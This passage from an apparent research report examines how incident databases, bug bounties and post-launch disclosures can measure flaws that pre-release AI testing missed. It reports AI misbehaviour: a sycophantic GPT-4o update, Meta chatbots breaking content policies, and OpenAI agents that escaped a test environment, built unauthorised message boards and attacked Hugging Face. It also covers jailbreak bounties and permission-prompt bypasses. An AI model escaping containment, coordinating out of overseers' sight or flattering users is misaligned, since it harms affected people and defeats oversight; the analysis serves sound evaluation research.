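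The effects of the six filters multiply. If one kind of failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter, about 53% of cases reach the database. If another kind has a 50% chance at each, fewer than 2% do. Even if the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 34 times as many cases of the first. So q, the share of misses that become public, probably differs a lot between kinds of failure and can't be treated as a single number for a model. A model whose flaws mostly attract little attention will seem better tested than one whose flaws are embarrassing.

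### Who finds the stories, and who shares them

Richards and colleagues analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AIID in March 2025. They caution that the press prefers surprising or controversial cases, that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents the press covers, and that almost all submitted reports are in English. Most contributors had submitted a single report, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors. Agarwal and Nene found a similar concentration in May 2024, when four named people accounted for about half of all incidents.

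So few people do the work that their habits and interests affect the data. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stop looking for articles on an incident when new ones add nothing interesting, or when they run out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this focus may reflect the choices of a small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

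Researchers can't reliably use the Lincoln index to estimate how many incidents are missing from two of these databases, because the databases share sources. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM draw on largely the same news, and AIAAIC had submitted 25 incidents to the AIID by May 2024. The estimate would therefore be too low, and it would leave out harms that newspapers never report.

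Researchers could avoid depending on journalists and editors by collecting failures directly from social media, but the sample would then depend on what people like to share. Suppose 1,000 users get an absurd answer and another 1,000 get a subtly wrong calculation. If 5% of the first group and 0.1% of the second post theirs, there will be 50 posts about the absurd answer and one about the calculation. A researcher who keeps only widely shared posts will probably miss the calculation error. Popular posts also lead other people to try the same prompt, which adds examples even though the failure is no more common in ordinary use. Such a collection could be very good for discovering kinds of failure that testers hadn't thought of, but it would be a bad guide to how often they occur.

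### Why the count can rise while the risk falls

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes together three things: how ready people are to notice and report a failure, how much they use the system, and how often each use causes harm. In symbols,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share recorded.

If the number of entries in an incident database doubles, the amount of use, the harm per use, or the share of harms reported might have doubled. Someone judging pre-release testing wants to know the harm per use, which is the hardest of the three to obtain.

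Self-driving cars show how the calculation works when the data are good. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, and it recorded 537 matching incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles even though the count nearly doubled. The mileage is a rough estimate based on industry figures, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

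Chatbot companies have no comparable duty to report every harmful conversation, and most do not publish the number of conversations on a given subject. Mengesha and colleagues still tried the same calculation for conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

### The self-harm case

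The researchers first had a language model search the AIID for matching entries and estimate how many cases each one represented. The model found two entries for 2024, both about individual suicides, and counted two cases. For 2025 it found twelve entries and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Six of the twelve entries concerned individual people. Three described safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The remaining three were composites, which summarised a pattern rather than a single event. One composite came from a warning by the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. Another came from an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The third came from an assessment of several platforms' chatbot characters that seemed designed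 to promote harms, including suicide.

Mengesha and colleagues attribute the large jump to the OpenAI statement and the assessment of chatbot characters, but don't say how much of the range comes from each. Judging by the range's last digits, the language model probably assigned these two entries round numbers in the tens of thousands or more, and the other ten entries between 14 and 25 cases combined.

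OpenAI's statement covered people who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, however ChatGPT replied to them, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than a count of harmful answers. The assessment covered characters rather than answers, and any character might have had thousands of conversations or none. Without these two large entries, the estimate for 2025 would be a few dozen at most.

AIM has a similar problem. The researchers found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composites by hand, one event remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

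Mengesha and colleagues describe the database figures as unrepresentative but consistent in direction with their main estimate. Under their published procedure, they should not conclude even that the direction is consistent, because the procedure requires at least three full matches in each year and the AIID had two for 2024.

Mengesha and colleagues based their main estimate on figures from OpenAI. The company reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published results on how often its models gave undesired answers in such conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues read as roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied both sets of figures to all chatbots used in the United States.

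| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired answer (harm) | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Harm per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of bad answers rose by two thirds while the chance of getting one fell by nearly half. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", their term for growing exposure with less harm per use, but give this classification a probability of only 58.6%. They assign 31.6% to the trend being unclassifiable and 9.8% to things getting worse.

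The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured its percentages on conversations it described as challenging, and ordinary ones should go better. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is also circular, and the incident databases contribute nothing to it. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's percentages, so dividing harm by exposure gives back an average of those percentages, weighted by how many people used chatbots each month.

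Even so, the estimate suggests how little the databases capture. The AIID has two entries for 2024, against an estimated 2.4 million bad answers. If the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be only one entry for every 12,000 bad answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the entries concern deaths and most bad answers do not lead to one. But a system card typically reports how often a model answers badly, and the databases have almost no record of bad answers that did not end in tragedy. Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident reporting cannot capture harms this private, and they call for surveys and data from the companies.

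### Attention and under-reporting

Comparisons between years are easier if the share of failures recorded stays the same, because a constant bias cancels out, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper on insuring AI systems whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) identify two opposing pressures on the AIID. Public attention to AI grows with its use, so people report more incidents. But AI also becomes routine, and incidents that would once have made the news no longer do. They suspect that the second effect, which increases under-reporting, is much stronger.

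They combined AIID incidents with lawsuits and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on moderation and banned accounts into an index of incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Their index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell to about a fifth of the 2023 level. They cautiously interpret this as a sign of improving reliability. But if the share of failures that anyone recorded had also fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, reliability would not have improved.

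When they repeated the calculation without the AIID, the ratio fell only to 31%. AIID entries grew more slowly than the other series, as one would expect if under-reporting were getting worse. But this isn't strong evidence, because the companies' figures also rise when they get better at detecting abuse.

Media attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's records into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some shrink, and some come and go. When a theme drops out of the news, the problem may have been solved, or journalists may have lost interest. A developer that launches a model after journalists have stopped covering its particular weakness will appear to have missed fewer problems before release.

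### What an entry can support

A well-sourced entry can establish that a failure happened, and one court filing or company admission is enough to refute a claim that a system never does something. Entries can also provide a minimum number of cases, but only after someone has removed the duplicates and composites. Doing so reduced the 77 AIM entries to three events.

The dates on entries vary in quality. AIID editors use the day of the harmful event if they know it, otherwise the day harm first occurred or, failing that, the date of a lawsuit or an article. A reliable date shows that the flaw existed by then, but it may have existed for months beforehand.

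Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list evaluating safety measures as one use of incident reports. To judge pre-release tests from the databases, researchers would need at least four more pieces of information about each incident.

The most basic detail about an incident is the model version. In the self-harm case, ChatGPT's default model changed twice in 2025, and the rate of undesired answers fell from about 60% to 8%. An entry that gives only "ChatGPT" and the year could refer to any of the three versions, each of which had its own pre-release tests.

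Knowing when a failure first occurred, rather than when it caused harm, would help separate flaws present at launch from those a later update introduced. Users rarely know this, but a developer could often find out by searching its logs or running the same prompt on the launch version.

Researchers could turn incident counts into rates if they knew each version's exposure, meaning how many conversations of the relevant kind it had handled. Even a rough estimate that distinguished a hundred thousand conversations from a hundred million would be much better than none.

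Lastly, the entry would need to record whether the developer knew about the flaw before release. Companies have legal reasons not to volunteer this. Since 2023, AIID editors have tagged reports that contain a response from the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the 163 tagged reports didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. In the few that did, the companies promised to learn from the failure but didn't say what they had learned.

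Compulsory reporting might produce better answers, but they might not be made public. The EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI require some incident reports, and New York's law will do so from 2027, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that none of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. A regulator could ask every reporting company whether it had known about the flaw before launch, then publish how many said yes and how many said no without identifying any of them.

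## What flaw reports and bug bounty records can show

Incident databases mostly contain failures that hurt somebody. People who hunt for flaws can report them before they do harm, and usually explain how to reproduce them, so their reports resemble a developer's own red-teaming results more closely than news stories do. But the companies that receive the reports decide which flaws to accept and pay for, and they publish very few of the reports.

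### From discovery to payment

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Suppose a researcher discovers how to read other customers' conversations with Claude. Under the May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public bounty, she reports the flaw through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, with steps to reproduce it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, then checks whether the flaw is real and decides what to pay. She must keep the flaw secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that she can publish.

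Some bug bounty rules affect what anyone can later count. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first person to report it. If several vulnerabilities have one underlying cause, it pays once. For a month after it releases a product in preview or beta, it treats reports about that product as "non-core", which presumably lowers the reward and gives people less reason to search a new feature just after launch.

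The rules also mention a project to fix ways of bypassing the prompt that asks for permission before Claude Code runs a command. Anthropic still welcomes reports of these bypasses, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the project is going to fix them. Such a flaw is still in the product even though the company knows about it. For calculating a catch rate, this is very different from two outsiders finding the same flaw, but both reports would be labeled "duplicate".

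Many companies don't pay for flaw reports, or have no way to receive them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a formal policy for accepting reports without payment, and 8% gave little more than a contact address. They found no reporting channel for the remaining 36%. An outsider who discovers a flaw in one of those companies' products can post it on social media or leave it unreported.

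### What the reporting forms ask for

The FLARE-AI survey, which Longpre and colleagues published in June 2026, compares 12 reporting systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. It covers the forms used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and security bodies such as the US agency CISA, as well as the main incident databases. Anthropic has since closed the form that the survey covered and sends people to its public bounty instead.

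The systems differ in what they accept. CISA's form is for security incidents, Google's is for vulnerabilities (weaknesses that could lead to an incident), and the OECD's proposed framework accepts incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities. Their forms also vary in length. OpenAI's security bounty form has 7 fields, 4 of them compulsory, while the form for ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's database of attacks on AI, has 53. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted detail, while the people who file reports wanted short forms.

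Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw while breaking a product's terms of service, or who works for the company concerned, may therefore decide not to report it.

Most of these systems lack version details, which is the biggest obstacle to comparing their reports with pre-release testing. A report filed in late April 2026 about "Claude Opus" could concern Opus 4.6 or 4.7, and people use both through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products.

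Only two of the forms, Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, include a question about whether the flaw is already public. This matters because jailbreaks often appear on social media first. If twenty people read about one and report it, there will be twenty reports of a single discovery.

Longpre and colleagues built their own form, also called FLARE-AI. It has up to 30 fields, 6 of them compulsory, and can send one report to several developers and databases. Wide use of the form would improve the records but also put the same discovery in many places. Anyone who combined the databases would need to use each report's identifier to avoid counting duplicates.

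### What companies will pay for

When OpenAI launched its first bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the models' behaviour. It argued that these were not discrete bugs it could fix directly, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. In a 2024 copy of its rules, OpenAI directed such problems to a separate feedback form and offered no payment for them.

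Most companies still accept and exclude roughly the same kinds of flaws. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, nine accepted flaws that expose data and none excluded them, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. One accepted hallucinations, where a model states invented things as fact, and six excluded them. Some of the reasons for these exclusions are sensible. Google pointed out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that completely preventing jailbreaks may be impossible.

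The largest developers now run several programmes, and their treatment of harmful answers varies.

| Programme | Open to | Harmful answers and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Jailbreaks excluded; other flaws that lead directly to harm considered case by case |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on a set biology challenge |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Public | Excluded; reports go to an email address |
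| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Public | Three of four kinds of prompt attack accepted; content violations go elsewhere |

A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Both programmes are strict about what qualifies. OpenAI's earlier challenge covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, and offered the full reward only to the first person whose prompt got answers to all five of the challenge's questions.

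This is a reasonable way to spend money on the most dangerous failures, but it leaves most ordinary bad answers out of the bounty record. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the AIID incidents involving companies in their sample, while only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The first figure reflects what newspapers tend to cover, so the true gap may be smaller. Companies may also accept reports of flaws that their policies don't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy doesn't mention AI.

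A bounty's scope can still severely distort a catch rate. Suppose a developer's testers catch ten security flaws and ten kinds of harmful answer before release, and outsiders later find another ten of each. If the bounty accepts only security flaws, its records will show that the testers missed ten security flaws and no harmful answers. The developer will seem to have caught half of the security flaws and every kind of harmful answer, although its testers did equally well at both.

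The missing reports might be in the separate channels for content, but outsiders can't see what those channels receive. In the FLARE-AI survey, 9 of the 12 systems had some way to make a report public. OpenAI's form for harmful content was one of the three that did not.

A programme can also exclude flaws that occur too rarely. OpenAI (2026) requires an attack in which hidden text hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for the Safety Bug Bounty. The rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes an attack that works one time in five, which could still do a lot of damage. System cards regularly report failure rates of a few percent, so a weakness can be prominent in a card and still occur too rarely for the bounty. OpenAI may also move a report between its safety and security programmes, so an outsider who adds up the two totals needs to know which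 programme counts it.

### The DEF CON exercise of 2024

Companies seldom explain why they reject reports, but a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, shows in unusual detail how such decisions are made. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants spent two days in August 2024 looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, running with a filter called WildGuard. They filed 200 reports and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

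The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's documented intent and scope. They wrote documentation with deliberately unachievable claims to give participants something to disprove. A panel then judged whether each report concerned something important, had enough evidence and contradicted the documentation.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown only one example of a known failure, such as a single prompt that got past the filter. The panel wanted evidence that the model failed systematically. A model that sometimes gives random answers will always produce a few bad ones, so one bad answer doesn't show whether the documented failure rate is wrong.

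Participants found this frustrating, so during the first day the panel added $50 awards for interesting single prompts alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. People quickly learned to produce jailbreaks in bulk for $50 each, and at the end of the day the panel stopped paying the smaller award for them. A jailbreak that earned $50 that afternoon would have earned nothing that morning or the next day.

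McGregor and colleagues don't give the number of accepted reports, and the payments allow only a rough estimate. One participant received a $1,000 bonus and at least two $500 awards. If all the other payments were $50 or $500, the panel paid for between 20 and 110 of the 200 reports. The same participant earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid, so one person's interests strongly influenced what the exercise found.

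Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The panel accepted this and changed the documentation to say that the model was unsuitable for legal advice, but the model's behavior stayed the same. Someone counting repairs would have to decide whether to include a change made only to the documentation.

While processing reports, the panel also found that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking its answer. Many of the reports therefore described a weakness of this setup that tests of OLMo or WildGuard alone might not have revealed.

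The best feature of the exercise was its log of every prompt and answer. When a participant claimed that the model usually failed, the panel could check how many times it had succeeded. Spot checks found several reports whose data did not support their claims. If a bounty program receives only failing examples, its reviewers cannot check claims about failure rates in this way.

### What the published totals count

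The figures that developers publish are mainly counts of rewarded reports and sums of money, and neither reveals how hard people searched.

OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 209 reports by March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. DIGIT gave the total as 417 a year later. The pace rose from about 9 a month in the first two years to about 17 a month in the third. OpenAI had raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 at the start of that third year, and researchers had many more products to search. The rise could be due to either change or to less secure products, and the totals don't show which. The Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded two reports within days of opening, too few to draw conclusions from.

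Google's payments for AI flaws rose even faster. In 2024 it received about 150 reports on AI and paid $55,000, and about one in six reports led to an important improvement, according to MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024*. In 2025 its AI-related payments were $890,000, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. If both figures cover the same kinds of flaw, payments grew about sixteenfold in a year.

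Much of that growth came from Google's expanded search for flaws. In April 2025 it held its first invitation-only hacking event devoted to AI, in Tokyo, which brought in more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. It also launched a separate bounty programme for AI that year. The rise in payments is therefore poor evidence that Google's testing missed more flaws.

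The most informative figures come from another of these events, held in Mexico City in October, because they include some measure of effort. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* reports that 38 people filed 107 reports over three days, or roughly one report per person per day. They searched Android and Google's cloud services as well as AI, so that rate can't be compared with any test of a model. The payments also grew after the event, reaching $566,000 for the same 107 reports according to Google's later review.

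The usefulness of a total also depends on what has been excluded from it. Google (2025) counted 337 "unique, valid" reports on its Chrome browser in 2024. This total is suitable for measuring how many flaws Google learned about, but it leaves out the duplicate reports that researchers need to estimate how many flaws remain.

Confidentiality agreements also limit what records from the private programmes can show. Anthropic forbids participants in its model safety bounty to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. If no universal jailbreak from the programme becomes public, the reason could be that participants found none or that Anthropic did not let them disclose what they found.

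### How overlap gives an estimate

The Lincoln index estimates the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches. It follows capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, put them back, and count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

In the earlier example, with 40 flaws on one list, 30 on the other and 12 on both, the estimate was 100. Suppose the first list comes from a company's own testers and the second from outsiders. The insiders' 40 flaws then serve as a test of the outsiders, who found 12 of them, or 30%. If the outsiders are equally good at finding the flaws that the insiders missed, their 30 discoveries are 30% of everything there is to find, which gives the total of 100. In general, for lists of length *a* and *b* with *m* flaws in common,

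estimated total = a × b / m.

Chance alone makes this a rough figure. With these numbers, any total from about 70 to 170 is compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

Both groups tend to find the same easy flaws, which can distort the estimate of the total more. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard. Insiders have a 70% chance of finding each easy flaw, outsiders have a 50% chance, and both have a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, insiders find 40 flaws and outsiders find 30, but they share 18 instead of the 12 expected if all flaws were equally easy to find. The estimate is then 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67, which is a third too low.

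Bounties can also cause the opposite error. Since a company pays only the first person to report a flaw, experienced hunters have reason to avoid the obvious places, where somebody has probably already looked. If insiders looked in those places, the lists will share fewer flaws than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too high. The two effects could cancel out, but nobody could tell from the totals whether they had.

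### Why a launch breaks the estimate

The insiders' flaws also have to stay unfixed while the outsiders search, but developers normally repair much of what their testers find before release.

Suppose again that a model has 100 flaws, that insiders find 40, and that the developer fixes 30 of those before launch. The released model has 70 flaws, including the 10 that the developer knew about and left in. Outsiders search as well as before and find 30% of the 70, which is 21 flaws. Only 3 of them are among the 10 known ones. An analyst who applies the formula to the two lists gets 40 × 21 / 3, or 280. This is nearly three times the 100 flaws present before the repairs and four times the 70 that remained after them.

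If the developer fixes all 40, outsiders find 18 of the remaining 60 and no flaw appears on both lists. The formula then divides by zero and gives no finite estimate. Fixing more of the known flaws therefore raises the estimate of undiscovered ones.

Updates after launch cause a similar error. If a later change adds 30 new flaws and outsiders find 9 of them, the outsiders' list grows from 21 to 30 while the overlap stays at 3. The estimate rises to 400, even though the insiders could not have found those 9 flaws, which did not exist when they searched.

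An analyst who knew which flaws the developer had left in could correct part of the calculation. Using only those 10 as the first list gives 10 × 21 / 3, or 70, which is the true number for the released model. But an overlap of only three flaws is compatible with any total from about 35 to 300. The 10 are also unlikely to be typical, because developers leave flaws in place when they seem minor or are hard to fix, and such flaws may be easier or harder to rediscover than the rest.

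A better method is for both groups to search the same frozen version of the model without seeing each other's results. To avoid delaying the launch, a developer could keep a copy from before the repairs and later give outsiders private access to it, with the same rules on what counts as a flaw. The main drawbacks would be the time required of the outsiders and the risk of letting more people use a less protected model.

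Existing bounties are not set up for comparing pre-release and post-launch findings. Anthropic gives participants in its model safety programme access to whatever model and filters are current, so two reports a few months apart may concern different systems. OpenAI did announce a clear cutoff for its biology programme, with only GPT-5.6 in scope after July 27, 2026.

Outsiders sometimes look for flaws before release too. In August 2024 Anthropic invited them to attack safeguards it had not yet deployed, and it ran another test like this in 2025. A flaw found in such a test counts as a pre-release finding, even though the company paid a bounty for it.

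### What a released log would need

A useful log would give the dates when each flaw was discovered, reported and repaired, and the exact version it was found in. An outsider could then exclude flaws that arose after launch and identify those that were repaired too early for anyone else to rediscover them.

Comparing flaw counts between models requires knowing how many hours people spent searching, including the hours that produced nothing. Suppose outsiders find 20 flaws in one model after 1,000 hours and 40 in the next after 10,000 hours. The second model has twice as many reported flaws, but people found only 4 per 1,000 hours, compared with 20 in the first. Even these rates can mislead, because people find the easy flaws first and later hours usually yield less. The fairest comparison would be between the first 1,000 hours on each model.

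The log should keep rejected reports, with the reason for each rejection. A company can reject a report because the flaw doesn't exist, because it is real but out of scope, or because one example is too little evidence, and a researcher with different rules might want to include reports of the last two kinds. The log should also keep duplicates and note whether an outsider or the company's own staff made the earlier discovery. Severity ratings would help only if the people assigning them used the same scale.

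Anthropic already keeps a similar public record of security holes that Claude finds in other people's open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). For each finding, it first publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description. Changing the description would change the hash, so when Anthropic later releases the details, including the exact version of the code, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them.

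Withdrawn and duplicate findings remain visible in the record. This was useful in November 2026, when three of the published totals were lower than in October. Anthropic explained that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings, and that it had stopped counting these duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

On launch day, a developer could publish a hash of its written description of each flaw found before release. Attackers could not learn about the flaws from the hashes. If a user reported a flaw six months later, the developer could reveal the matching description and prove that it had known about the flaw at launch. Anyone could also see which hashes the developer had never explained. The descriptions would have to be specific, because a developer that had recorded only "sometimes gives harmful advice" could claim to have foreseen almost anything.

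## What developers disclose after launch and what stays internal

Unless a developer publishes hashes of its findings, outsiders can learn what it knew at launch only if it explains itself later, a court releases its documents or an investigator reads its files. Such accounts can show that the developer knew about a flaw it seemed to have missed and released the model anyway. Even then, it may be unclear whether the company as a whole knew, since one employee may have seen a problem that the people in charge of the launch never heard about.

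### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) criticised that explanation as thin but welcomed OpenAI's much longer one on May 2.

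OpenAI gave a longer explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, it had run automated tests of the model's maths, coding and chat, and safety tests that focused mainly on direct harms by malicious users. Staff experts had talked to the model, and a small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the launch process didn't yet include their work.

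The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI suspects that one cause of the model's flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In hindsight, the A/B test was poorly suited to finding this flaw, because it also measured whether users liked the answers, and flattery tends to improve that result.

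Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it launched the update.

OpenAI calls the episode a miss, which fits the definition because no tester had identified the flaw. But the testers who disliked the model's tone may have noticed an effect of the sycophancy, so one could argue that OpenAI knew about the flaw and shipped it anyway. A workable rule is to count a flaw as found if somebody described it well enough for a colleague to reproduce it. Calling the model "slightly off" doesn't meet that standard. OpenAI hasn't published the testers' notes, though, and if a tester had recorded the model praising a terrible business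 plan, OpenAI would have shipped a known flaw under this rule.

The distinction matters because better tests can keep developers from missing a flaw, but if they knew about the flaw and shipped anyway, they need a different way of deciding when to launch. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over testers' concerns even when the A/B results looked good.

It is hard to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't describe how testers felt about the others. If they had found every update slightly off, their complaint about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem. Companies tend to write long explanations only when a launch goes badly, so outsiders rarely hear about warnings that proved unfounded.

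Outsiders also had very little to compare the failure with. OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards for big launches, but it expected this update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Most of the public record of the update's pre-release testing therefore comes from an explanation OpenAI wrote after the update failed.

### Internal tests that reached a court

Lawsuits can reveal test results that a company would not have published. New Mexico's attorney general is suing Meta, accusing it of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified as an expert witness. He cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. He also told the court that Meta had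 released chatbot features without proper testing, according to MLex's *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*.

The 67% failure rate is an example of a known and shipped flaw only if Meta released the version it tested. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) describes the product as unreleased. If it refers to the same tests, the public never used the version that failed, and the result may be closer to an example of a flaw caught before launch. The rate was also reported as "up to" 67%, which implies that this was the worst result in a set, so it shouldn't stand for the chatbots' overall failure rate.

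Other documents in the case concern warnings from Meta's safety staff, who repeatedly raised concerns about offering chatbots as companions, according to a Reuters report relayed by Storyboard18. The filings allege that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved access for minors despite warnings that the bots could enable sexual or romantic interactions. These warnings were much more specific than the complaints about GPT-4o, but they were predictions about a type of product. To count one as a pre-release finding, a researcher would want to know whether anyone had seen a chatbot behave this way before Meta released it.

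Court documents are also a selective source, because the state's lawyers have an incentive to present only the tests that went badly. The documents can prove that Meta knew about particular problems, but they can't show what share of its chatbots' problems it had found.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

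| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents' activity causes an outage |
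| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilds the server |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to connect its agents with the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
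| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The delay before detection depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI connected the attack with its agents nine days after July 11, but about eight weeks after the internal team saw agents breaking the rules. The public found out ten weeks after the first unauthorised message. A report that gave only the dates of the attack and the disclosure would have made OpenAI's monitoring look much faster than it was.

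Under the rule suggested for GPT-4o, somebody at OpenAI had found this flaw in May, because the team had seen specific, forbidden behaviour. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They blocked a security hole, rebuilt the server and let the evaluations restart. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Unlike the vague concern about GPT-4o, which reached the people who made the decision, this precise observation did not reach the decision-makers.

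The reports also give counts that news stories usually lack. At OpenAI's request, two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so between 1% and 6% of them used the board. An incident database would probably record all this as one incident.

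The most useful detail for future testing is the conditions under which agents behaved badly. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 exercises in the test had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Agents also behaved worse when OpenAI allowed them a very large amount of reasoning. A developer could test for this before release by giving a model an impossible task and plenty of time, then watching what it does.

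Outsiders still couldn't repeat OpenAI's own evaluation. Forlini points out that the company left out the prompt it had given the agents. METR notes that OpenAI also removed some quantitative details from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

The information also came out in stages. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on July 21 and updated it on July 29 and August 26, and its staff gave a conference talk in between. Axios reported the warnings of May and June only after the technical report came out. Anyone who classified the failure in July would have had good reason to think it took OpenAI completely by surprise.

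### Failures found by rereading old logs

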